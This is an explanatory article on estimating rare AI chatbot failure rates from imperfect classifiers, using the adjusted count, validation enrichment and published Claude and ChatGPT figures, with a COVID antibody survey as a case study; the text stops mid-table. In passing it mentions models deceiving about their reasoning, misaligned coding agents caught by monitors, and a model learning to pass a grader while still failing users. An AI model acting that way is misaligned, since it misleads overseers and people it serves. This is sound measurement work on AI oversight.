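# Estimating how often rare AI failures occur in deployment from an imperfect classifier

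## What a classifier's count measures when failures are rare

Quantification is the task of estimating what share of a collection of unlabelled items belongs to a given class. Unlike classification, it doesn't require a label for each item. Epidemiologists call it prevalence estimation and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Companies that run AI chatbots face the same problem in estimating how often their systems produce a harmful or failed output, such as encouragement of self-harm. Nobody can read every conversation, so the company runs a classifier, a program that flags the conversations it identifies as failures, and counts the flags. If only one conversation in a thousand is a failure, most of the flagged conversations may be harmless, in which case the count mainly reflects the classifier's mistakes.

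The alternative is to have people label a random sample, but the rarer the failures, the more conversations they must label. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calculated that a 95% confidence interval of ±25% of the estimate requires about 100 labelled items for a class that makes up 40% of the total, and about 1,500 for a class that makes up 4%. By the usual normal approximation, the same precision at 0.1% requires roughly 61,000 conversations, about 61 of which will be failures. A platform that wants a new figure every day therefore has good reason to look for a method that needs less labelling.

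### The flag rate and its correction

The quantity to estimate is the prevalence, which is the true share of failures in a stated population, counted in a stated unit. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations contain one failed message each, the chatbot writes an average of ten messages per conversation, and the failures reached 1,000 of 50,000 users. The prevalence is then 0.1% of conversations, 0.01% of messages and 2% of users. All three figures are correct, but a reader who does not know the unit cannot compare them with figures from elsewhere. The classifier's error rates also depend on the unit. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of harmless ten-message conversations, because each contains ten chances for an error.

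The true-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real failures that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags; medical writers usually report its complement, specificity. The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags. Classify-and-count is the practice of reporting the flag rate as if it were the prevalence.

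Take 1,000,000 conversations of which 1,000 are failures, and a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Classify-and-count gives a failure rate of 0.58%, which is 5.8 times the true rate. Only about 14% of the flagged conversations are failures. The classifier still labels 99.5% of conversations correctly, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. A program that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly.

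The table also contains the correction. Every flagged item is either a failure that the classifier caught or a harmless item that it mistook for one. The caught failures make up TPR × prevalence of all items, and the mistaken ones make up FPR × (1 − prevalence). Adding them gives

flag rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence).

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence turns this into

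flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × prevalence.

So the flag rate starts from a floor equal to the FPR, which it would show even if there were no failures at all, and climbs from there in proportion to the prevalence. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the slope recovers the prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the adjusted count, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, it is (0.5795% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) = 0.1%. If these rates are exact, so is the estimate, even though it doesn't identify which of the 5,795 flags are correct.

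The formula breaks down when TPR equals FPR, because the classifier then flags failures and harmless items equally often and its flag rate is the same at every prevalence. It can also give impossible estimates. If the flag rate is below the assumed FPR, the estimate is negative, so Forman limits the result to the range from zero to the total number of items. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, treat an impossible estimate as evidence of a mismatch between the flag rate and the assumed error rates, since no true prevalence could have produced that combination. When the mismatch is more than sampling noise, replacing a negative estimate with zero hides a useful warning.

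In their worked example, the correction cuts the estimate by more than half. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had compared the rapid test with a laboratory reference and found it positive for 208 of 221 infected people and 1 of 32 uninfected people. Those results give a TPR of 94.1%, an FPR of 3.1%, and an adjusted count of 2.4%. However, the FPR is based on a single false positive, and the standard error of the corrected estimate, 3.7 percentage points, is larger than the estimate itself. This instability gets worse as the true rate approaches zero.

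Rogan and Gladen set out the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they judged the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. Sebastiani (2014), in *Text Quantification*, traces the idea to a 1966 epidemiology paper by Gart and Buck. In the early 2000s, machine learning researchers estimated class shares mostly to improve classifiers. Forman's 2005 paper made the share itself the goal and named the task quantification. He derived the same formula from the counts in a two-by-two table, without citing the medical literature. He tested prevalences from 5% to 95%, and acknowledged that other methods might do better on rare classes and that showing this would take a much larger benchmark.

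### Why the bias grows as failures become rarer

A tempting shortcut is to measure once how far classify-and-count overstates the truth and to divide by that factor ever after. In the example the factor would be 5.8. It holds only at a prevalence of 0.1%, as the error term makes clear. Subtracting the prevalence from the flag rate leaves

error = FPR × (1 − prevalence) − (1 − TPR) × prevalence,

and dividing by the prevalence gives the relative error:

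relative error = FPR × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence − (1 − TPR).

The last term is the loss from missed failures. It is 20% here at any prevalence, and it could not exceed 100% even if the classifier missed every failure. The term with the FPR is divided by the prevalence, so it grows without limit as failures become rarer. The table below varies the prevalence and keeps the classifier fixed.

| True prevalence | Failures per million | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged total ÷ failures |
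|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 4,500 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 5.8 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | about 5,000 | 51 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | about 5,000 | 501 |

The number of wrong flags barely changes from row to row because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row. At 10% prevalence, the classifier undercounts. *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data* (Dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which the error of classify-and-count changes linearly with prevalence and is zero at exactly one value. The method overestimates prevalence below that value and underestimates it above. For this classifier, the value is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), or about 2.4%, where the false positives and missed failures cancel and the count is correct.

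Because false positives and missed positives cancel in a count, a classifier that makes fewer mistakes can give a less accurate total. Sebastiani compares a classifier with 18 false positives and 20 missed positives to one with 20 of each. The second makes more mistakes but gets the total right. However, this balance holds only for the class mix on which it was measured. Forman trained a classifier on 100 positives and 100 negatives that scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, a standard summary of precision and recall, but its count was wrong as soon as the test data departed from an even split. In *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, Tasche (2016) examined classifiers trained specially so that their errors balance. He concluded that unadjusted counts can work in principle if the prevalence in the new data is the same, or nearly the same, as in the training data. To check that condition,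 a company would already need an estimate of the prevalence in deployment.

The flagged total overstates the number of failures but understates changes in that number. If the developer halves the failures in the running example, from 1,000 to 500, the flagged total falls from 5,795 to about 5,398, a drop of only 7%. Anyone comparing two versions of a chatbot by their raw flag rates will therefore tend to see little difference, even when the difference in actual failures is large.

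### Which enrichment the correction tolerates

The calculations so far assume that the TPR and FPR are known. In practice, a developer estimates them on a validation set, a collection of items with trusted labels. A random sample of traffic would contain almost no failures, so developers use enriched data, in which they deliberately make failures more common than in deployment. The TPR and FPR estimated from enriched data may not apply to deployment, depending on how the developer enriched it.

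The adjusted count relies on label shift, the assumption that two datasets differ only in their class proportions, while the items within each class have the same distribution. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021) point out in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* that TPR and FPR are then the same in both datasets, because each rate concerns only one class. Forman built this assumption into his experiments by removing positives or negatives at random to vary the class mix, and he explicitly excluded cases in which the character of a class changes over time.

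Suppose a developer builds a validation set from 2,000 randomly drawn failures and 2,000 randomly drawn harmless conversations. Failures are 500 times as common in this enriched sample as in deployment traffic. The classifier should still flag about 1,600 of the failures and about 10 of the harmless conversations, which gives the correct TPR of 80% and FPR of 0.5%. But precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common failures are. It is over 99% in the validation set and about 14% in deployment, so the validation figure is not evidence that flags in deployment are reliable.

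Choosing harmless items for their difficulty, however, can inflate the measured FPR. Near-miss negatives are harmless items that resemble failures, such as a novelist's dialogue about suicide or a nurse's question about overdoses. They are useful for training and stress-testing a classifier, and people who assemble test sets naturally collect them. Suppose that near-misses make up a tenth of harmless traffic, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them and no other harmless items. The FPR in deployment is a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%, as before. If near-misses make up half of the harmless items in the validation set, the measured FPR is 2.5%. The adjusted count is then minus 2.5%, which is cut off at zero, so the developer reports no failures when there are 1,000.

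At this prevalence, much smaller distortions in the validation set make the estimate badly wrong. If near-misses make up 11% of the harmless validation items instead of the correct 10%, the measured FPR is 0.55% and the estimate drops from 0.1% to 0.04%. At 12%, the estimate is below zero. If the validation set has no near-misses, the measured FPR is zero and the estimate is 0.72%, about seven times the true rate.

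The false positive rate (FPR) is an average over many kinds of harmless item, weighted by how common each kind is, so it changes when the test set has a different share of near-misses than real traffic. Dos Reis and colleagues also treat the negative class as a mixture of everything that is not the target, and warn that when there are very many kinds, the available examples may not represent the whole class. A developer who knows the true weights can correct the FPR by measuring it separately on near-misses and on other harmless items, then weighting each rate by that group's share of harmless traffic. This correction fails when nobody recorded how the near-misses got into the test set, or how common they are outside it.

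The TPR is also an average over kinds of failure, and selection can distort it in the same way. Known failures often come from user complaints, staged attacks by testers, or the classifier's own earlier flags, none of which randomly sample all failures. However, errors in the TPR affect the estimate less. If the developer believes the TPR is 90% when it is 80%, the estimate in the running example falls from 0.1% to 0.089%. An error in the TPR rescales the estimate roughly in proportion, whereas an error in the FPR directly shifts the result of the subtraction, which is tiny to begin with.

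Enrichment of the training data raises fewer difficulties for the adjusted count. It changes which classifier the developer ends up with, perhaps one that flags more freely, but the formula needs only the error rates of that finished classifier on representative items of each class. (Averaging predicted probabilities is more exposed, since the probabilities themselves depend on the class mix in training.)

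Even a well-made validation set goes out of date. Sebastiani notes that a medical screening test typically has known and fairly constant error rates, while a classifier usually does not. New users may bring new kinds of harmless conversation, and a new version of the chatbot may fail in new ways. Either change would violate the label shift assumption. González, Moreo and Sebastiani, in *Dataset shift in binary quantification*, simulated several kinds of change between datasets and found no existing method robust to all of them. If the flag rate in the running example rises from 0.58% to 0.68%, failures may have more than doubled, to about 0.23% of conversations, or the FPR may have risen from 0.5% to 0.6% while the failure rate stayed the same. Telling these explanations apart requires newly labelled conversations from current traffic.

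## Published failure rates for Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies have begun to publish estimates of how often conversations with their chatbots go wrong, and many of these rates are below one in a thousand. Anthropic and OpenAI give enough detail about their figures for Claude and ChatGPT to calculate how much of each rate could be due to false positives.

### Severe reality distortion in Claude conversations

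In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that go against their values. The most common severe problem was what they call reality distortion potential, such as when the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information. The researchers measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe.

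The study sampled 1,499,397 random consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded conversations that had almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233 (7.35% of the sample). Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of distortion and on four aggravating factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. It rated about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the whole sample, as severe for reality distortion. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the rates of severe distortion as 1 in 1,300 for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

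All three figures are uncorrected flag rates, which the researchers report as prevalence. The pipeline follows Clio, a tool that uses language models to group and summarise conversations without anyone having to read them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. That result is good evidence for a claim that a tenth of conversations concern web development, but it is little help with a rate of 0.076%, which is about one-eightieth of the tool's error rate in that test.

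### What the confidence interval leaves out

Sharma and colleagues put 95% confidence intervals around their rates using the Wilson method, which works better for rates near zero than the usual normal approximation. The interval contains every proportion p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of conversations. For about 1,140 flags in 1,499,397 conversations, the interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%.

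The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it covers only sampling error, which is how much the number of flags would vary from one random sample to another. If the pipeline's overall false positive rate is 0.038%, about 570 of the 1,140 flags are false. A sample ten times as large would then narrow the interval around the same inflated rate.

At an FPR of 0.038%, half the flags would be false. The pipeline's FPR is the share of harmless conversations that pass the screen, multiplied by the share of those that Opus wrongly rates as severe. Only about 7.35% pass, so Opus would reach that FPR by wrongly rating about 0.52% of the harmless conversations it sees, or one in 190, as severe. Screening makes a low FPR easier to achieve, but keeping Opus's error rate below 0.52% is still demanding on a subjective four-level scale.

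The validation was too small to show whether Opus meets it. One person labelled 50 English conversations on seven scales each, giving 350 ratings. The conversations came from users who had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers included extra conversations that an initial classifier had rated as severe. Opus gave the same rating as the human 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time. Both figures are agreement rates on this enriched sample, pooled over all scales and levels. The researchers do not report an FPR.

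Agreement within one level is also a poor guide to the severe rate, because a moderate conversation rated as severe still counts as agreement. Anthropic estimates that moderate reality distortion occurs in about 1 in 245 conversations, more than five times as often as severe. If Opus rated one in twelve moderate conversations as severe, half of the severe flags would be false.

How many labels would it take to rule out the worst case, in which every flag is false? Suppose that people check n randomly chosen harmless conversations and find that the pipeline flagged none of them. If the true FPR is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nr). This falls to 5% when nr is about 3, so with 95% confidence the FPR is below

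3 / n.

This is the rule of three. Bringing the bound below 0.076% takes about 4,000 harmless conversations, and ruling out the possibility that half the flags are false takes about 8,000. Fifty conversations with no false flags would only show that the FPR is below about 6%, some 80 times the published rate. The screen reduces the number needed, because Opus rates only the conversations that Haiku doesn't discard. Checking about 290 harmless conversations that passed the screen would be enough to rule out the worst case, provided that Opus rated none of them as severe. Estimating the FPR, rather than bounding it, takes more conversations.

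Sharma and colleagues do address false positives for a second set of classifiers, which are meant to detect signs that a distortion has taken effect, such as a user acting on a false belief. They tuned these on a handful of positive examples and argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset. This argument limits the FPR only to roughly the flag rate, because false flags cannot outnumber all flags. The published rate for reality distortion that has taken effect is 0.048%. An FPR of 0.048% would be low by most standards, but it would account for every detection. The confirmed examples show that real cases exist in the feedback data, but not what share of the detections in ordinary traffic are real.

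### Could the Claude figures be too low?

The researchers have good reasons to think that they missed cases. Someone may act on Claude's advice, regret it and never return to say so, and they therefore describe their rates of distortion that took effect as a likely lower bound. Their argument concerns the TPR, and false positives push the other way. By the adjusted count, a flag rate f is below the true prevalence only if

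FPR × (1 − f) < (1 − TPR) × f.

Suppose half of the real cases leave a trace that the classifier catches. The 0.048% figure is a lower bound only if the FPR is below about 0.024%. At an FPR of 0.01%, the true rate would be about 0.076%, and at 0.03% it would be about 0.036%. Unless the FPR is known, the fact that some users never come back doesn't show whether 0.048% is too low or too high.

The screen also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, it discarded 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of distortion. Dividing 0.076% by the remaining 88.3% raises the estimate only to 0.086%. This correction is uncertain, partly because the test treated Opus's ratings as the truth. The screen also discarded 78.4% of the feedback conversations, compared with almost 93% of ordinary traffic, so it may miss a different share of real cases in ordinary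 traffic.

The claim in the paper's abstract that severe forms occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations is safer than the exact figure. Removing false positives would only lower the estimate, but missed cases could mean the true rate is above one in a thousand. If there were no false positives, a flag rate of 0.076% would correspond to a prevalence above 0.1% whenever the pipeline caught less than 76% of severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates. They also found that some ratings contradicted the summaries of the same conversations, and that some summaries were not faithful to the transcripts.

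### From flagged messages to flagged users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. For suicide, the estimates are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These rates describe the state of ChatGPT's users, not how often the chatbot failed, since it may have responded well to most of them.

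OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported numbers, and that the estimates may change materially. In a footnote, it explains that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. One in 10,000 is also its published message rate for psychosis and mania. It gives no precision or recall for these estimates and does not say whether it corrected them.

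False positives matter more for the user figure than for the message figure. If a user counts as soon as the classifier flags one message, a person with no signs of psychosis who sends n messages has n chances of being counted wrongly. With independent errors, the share of such users who receive at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ ≈ n × FPR, when n × FPR is small.

If a classifier has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 messages and each user sends 50 messages a week, it wrongly flags 0.05% of users each week. These false flags make up only a tenth of the published message rate of 0.01%, but they could account for five-sevenths of the published user rate of 0.07%. With 800 million weekly users, the minimum that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged could be false positives.

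The difference arises because real signs tend to cluster in the same users. Someone in a manic episode may send dozens of messages that show it but counts as one user, whereas independent errors are spread across the population, so nearly every one adds a new user. Errors can also cluster, for example if the classifier wrongly flags many messages from a novelist writing a delusional character. If each wrongly flagged user received five false flags, the same error rate would affect only 0.01% of users. Assuming independence therefore gives something close to the worst case. OpenAI does not explain how it uses message classifications to count users. It may require more than one flag or judge a user's messages as a whole, and either would reduce the problem.

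If a single flag is enough to count a user, the user rate also depends on how much people use the product. A person who sends 500 messages a week has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, ten times that of the average user in the example. If average use rose from 50 messages to 60, the share of wrongly flagged users would rise from 0.05% to 0.06% with no change in anyone's mental health.

### What a 65% fall means

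OpenAI also claimed that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, had reduced by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of the company's guidelines in difficult mental health conversations. It estimated the same reduction for self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the two versions to August 15 and October 3. A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a model.

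As the previous section showed, a constant number of false positives makes an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose that the grader flagged 1,000 responses by the August version and 350 out of the same number by the October version. If 200 of the flags were false each time, real failures fell from 800 to 150, or by 81%. In general, if a share s of the August flags were false and the number of false flags stayed the same, then

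true fall = measured fall / (1 − s).

The measured fall was 65%, so s cannot exceed 35%. At s = 35%, all the remaining October flags would be false and the true fall would be 100%. Under these conditions, 65% is an underestimate of the true fall.

The conclusion depends on the grader being equally accurate on both versions. Suppose 400 of the August flags were false and the October version's new phrasing reduced false flags to 50. Real failures would then have fallen only by half, from 600 to 300, while the flagged total would still have dropped by 65%. The grader might also miss more of the new version's failures. OpenAI uses the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model could learn to give responses that pass the grader but that a clinician would still object to.

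OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of a grader whose error rate changed with the model. On a set of difficult prompts about hate speech, the share of responses graded acceptable fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text. Its policies permit such translations, so the apparent decline was an artefact of the grading.

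Errors in selecting the mental health conversations distort the comparison less. If a third of the selected conversations have nothing to do with mental health and neither version fails in them, both failure rates are a third lower and the percentage fall between versions stays the same. That percentage would change only if the mix of selected conversations differed between the versions.

Other evidence supports an improvement but doesn't confirm its size. On OpenAI's test set for psychosis, mania and delusions, unacceptable responses fell about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. However, the company built its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made a large improvement over the August version more likely. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult mental health conversations counted 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model, but they compared it with the older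 GPT-4o rather than the August version. A true fall of 90% in production would appear as 65% if 28% of the August flags were false. It's equally possible that the update helped less on ordinary traffic than on the hardest cases.

### Correcting a rate by precision and recall

When a developer reports the precision and recall of its classifier, the obvious correction is to use both. Multiplying the flag rate by precision removes the false flags and leaves the share of items that the classifier rightly flagged. Dividing by recall (the TPR) adds back the failures that it missed:

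prevalence = flag rate × precision / recall.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the flag rate, precision and recall of a monitor for deception, meaning responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or what it did. The monitor read the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic and flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, it had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Multiplying each flag rate by precision and dividing by recall gives corrected rates of 4.6% and 2.0%.

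The result is valid only if the monitor's precision in production is also 81%. Under label shift, recall carries over from the validation set, but precision does so only if deception is equally common in both. If a share π of the validation set was deceptive, the reported figures imply that

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π).

OpenAI does not give π, so the table shows the FPR from this equation for several possible values of π, along with both flag rates after correction with the adjusted count.

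| Deceptive share of validation set | Implied FPR | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking | Fall between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.41% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 61% |
| 4.6% | 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 9.0% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 50% | 20% | below zero | below zero | – |

If the monitor has the same FPR and recall on both models, a single precision figure can't be right for both. In the second row, precision is 81% for o3 but only 55% for gpt-5-thinking, which has fewer real cases and almost as many false flags. The simple formula therefore gives 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking instead of the correct 1.4%. It also multiplies both raw flag rates by the same number, so the relative fall stays at 56%.

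The last row is impossible under label shift, because a monitor with an FPR of 20% would flag about a fifth of honest responses, and this one flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. The same contradiction arises for any deceptive share of OpenAI's dataset above about 9.6%. Validation sets for uncommon behaviours are often more enriched than that. If OpenAI's was, either its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary traffic, or its measured rates don't apply to ordinary traffic for some other reason.

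The remedy is to measure precision on flags from the traffic in question. By reading 100 randomly chosen flags, people can estimate precision to within about ten percentage points, whatever the prevalence, though they would need to do this separately for each model. For Claude, reading 100 of the 1,140 severe flags would show whether about half were false, and would take much less work than checking 4,000 harmless conversations. To protect privacy, however, the researchers let only automated classifiers process the raw transcripts in that sample, so people couldn't read the flagged ones. Estimating how many failures the classifier missed requires a separate audit of unflagged items.

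### Rates published in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI began to estimate failure rates before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, has the new model rewrite the final response, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) estimates that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, a failure rate of 0.0466%. In April, OpenAI estimated that its automated labels would mark 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns as potential violations of the same policy.

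The estimated rate of harassment violations rose by a fifth, but the difference is less than one response in 10,000, so an equally small change in the FPR could produce it. The two estimates also start from different conversations, one set with users of GPT-5.2 and the other with users of GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes the method as experimental and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. It can see these by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own production responses and comparing the rates. In the fabricated facts category, OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details creates false positives, possibly to different degrees for the two models.

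*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series and finds that its forecasts are informative about the rates of misbehaviour after release. They also do better than forecasts from deliberately difficult production data. This is useful evidence that the method can warn of a large deterioration, but weaker evidence about absolute rates. If the same automated judge labels the forecast and the outcome, its false positives raise both, so they can agree closely even when both are too high.

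The rarest failure in OpenAI's new figures comes from coding agents that it uses internally. A monitor rated their misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and it rated 0.01% of the responses sampled from both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as 3. It never gave a 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, the monitor's recall was 97.6%. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, which tests its consistency but doesn't add to the 21 independent examples of severe misbehaviour. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, and a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce the published rate even if no severe misalignment had occurred. OpenAI's reviewers already concentrate on transcripts that the monitor rates 3 or 4, so the company could estimate the monitor's precision from the share they confirm.

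## An antibody survey with a true rate near zero

Most published chatbot figures come without a false positive rate, so readers can't correct them. But researchers who measure the rate can still get a misleading result if they use too few negatives. The best-documented case is a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020. Tests had confirmed about 1,000 infections there. A Stanford University team co-led by Eran Bendavid concluded from the adjusted count that the true number was 50 to 85 times higher. Statisticians soon pointed out that every positive result in the survey could have been false, given the team's data.

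### Fifty positive tests among 3,330 people

On 3 and 4 April, the team took blood from 3,330 adults and children, recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements, at three drive-through sites. It used a rapid kit to test the samples for antibodies, which indicate a past infection. Fifty people tested positive, a flag rate of 1.50%.

The validation set consisted of blood samples from people whose infection status was already known. Argyropoulos (2020), in *Is the COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County really 50-85 fold*, arranges the results in two-by-two tables. In the manufacturer's tests, the kit flagged 78 of 85 positive samples and 2 of 371 negative ones. In Stanford's own tests, it flagged 25 of 37 positives and none of 30 negatives. Together, these give a TPR of 103/122, or 84.4%, and an FPR of 2/401, or 0.50%. The adjusted count is then

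(1.50% − 0.50%) / (84.4% − 0.5%) = 1.2%.

The preprint's text gives the combined TPR as 80.3%, which doesn't match these counts, although the team's combined estimate does. Using the mistaken 80.3% would raise the result by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The first version of the preprint reported three higher estimates instead of this 1.2%. The team first weighted the participants to match the county's population by zip code, sex and race, which raised the flag rate from 1.50% to 2.81%. It then applied the correction with three different sets of error rates. The manufacturer's data gave 2.49%, Stanford's gave 4.16%, and the two combined gave 2.75%. The claim of 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 times the confirmed cases, came from the lowest and highest estimates.

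The top of that range depends on the 30 negative samples tested at Stanford. None tested positive, so the measured FPR was zero and the formula subtracted nothing. But by the rule of three, 30 negative results only show that the FPR is below about 10%, which is more than six times the share of participants who tested positive.

### Why the controls could not rule out zero

If the kit's FPR were 1.5%, it would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people who had never been infected, and about six among 401 negative controls. The team saw only two positives among the controls. At that rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 6%, which is not low enough to rule out an FPR of 1.5% by the usual standard. The team's 95% interval for the combined FPR ran from 0.1% to 1.7%, which includes rates at which all 50 positives would be false.

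Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020) that the county's true infection rate was obviously above zero, but that the data were "consistent with zero". Jeffrey Spence, a genetics researcher at Stanford, found a separate mistake in the confidence intervals. The team appeared to have divided the variance by the number of participants one time too many, which made the intervals too narrow.

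The team later learned that the kit had flagged three of the manufacturer's 371 negatives, not two. The extra false positive raises the measured FPR to 0.75% and lowers the unweighted estimate from 1.2% to 0.9%. If the kit's true FPR were 1.5%, the chance of seeing so few false positives would also rise, to about 15%.

Spence overstated the problem in telling The Stanford Daily that nobody can accurately estimate a prevalence close to the false positive rate (FPR). In the running example, the prevalence is only a fifth of the FPR, yet the adjusted count recovers it exactly when the error rates are known. The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the FPR, which the team could reduce by testing more negative samples.

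The revised preprint, published at the end of April, pooled 13 sets of negative controls. The kit produced 16 false positives in 3,324 samples, whereas an FPR of 1.5% would have produced about 50. The revised prevalence estimate was 1.2% before weighting (95% interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after weighting (1.3% to 4.7%). The team also replaced its original intervals with bootstrap intervals. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the survey and the controls, recalculates the estimate each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), added a fourteenth set of negative controls and reported a narrower weighted interval of 1.3% to 4.2%.

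The team defended its original conclusion with some weaker arguments. It correctly said that zero was implausible because the county already had about 1,000 confirmed cases. But among roughly 1.9 million residents, those cases only show that at least 0.05% had been infected, which is far below 1.2%. The team also argued that the positives could all be false only if the kit had a TPR of 100%. This is wrong, because if nobody is infected, the flag rate equals the FPR whatever the TPR is.

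Pooling the controls also assumes that the kit has the same error rates everywhere. Argyropoulos points out that two laboratories might read a faint line on the kit differently, which could help explain why the TPR was 92% in the manufacturer's tests but only 68% in Stanford's. *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, published in Chance, calls even the revised intervals "much too narrow". *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) lets the error rates vary between laboratories and widens the unweighted interval to 0.3–2.4%.

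None of these calculations correct for who took part. People who suspected they had been infected may have been more likely to volunteer, which would make infection look more common in the county than it was, even after the adjustment. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the team measured. It also more than doubled the estimate, because the people who tested positive tended to belong to groups with few participants and therefore large weights. About 16 of the 50 positives were probably false, and any in those groups also received large weights.

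### The variance of the adjusted count

The adjusted count combines three measured rates, and each has its own sampling error. The delta method finds the combined uncertainty by asking how far the estimate moves when each input is slightly wrong. Write f for the flag rate and p for the prevalence, so that

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Differentiating with respect to each input shows that, for a small error e,

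- an error of e in the flag rate moves the estimate by e / (TPR − FPR);
- an error of e in the TPR moves it by −p × e / (TPR − FPR);
- an error of e in the FPR moves it by −(1 − p) × e / (TPR − FPR).

The sampling variance of a proportion x measured on m independent items is x(1 − x)/m. Suppose the flag rate comes from n unlabelled items, the TPR from n₁ known failures and the FPR from n₀ known harmless items. If the three samples are independent, squaring each effect and adding the results gives

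variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For the original Santa Clara data, uncertainty in the flag rate alone would give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, in the TPR 0.05 and in the FPR 0.41. These combine to 0.49 because their squares add. With the revision's 3,324 controls, the FPR's contribution falls to 0.14 points and the total to 0.30. The resulting 95% interval for the unweighted prevalence, 0.7% to 1.8%, agrees with the team's bootstrap.

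In the running example, suppose the developer estimated the TPR of 80% on 2,000 failures and the FPR of 0.5% on 2,000 harmless conversations, and that the measured rates happened to be exactly right. The table shows, in percentage points, the standard error that each input would cause on its own as failures become rarer.

| True prevalence | From the flag rate | From the TPR | From the FPR | Total standard error | Total ÷ prevalence |
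|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
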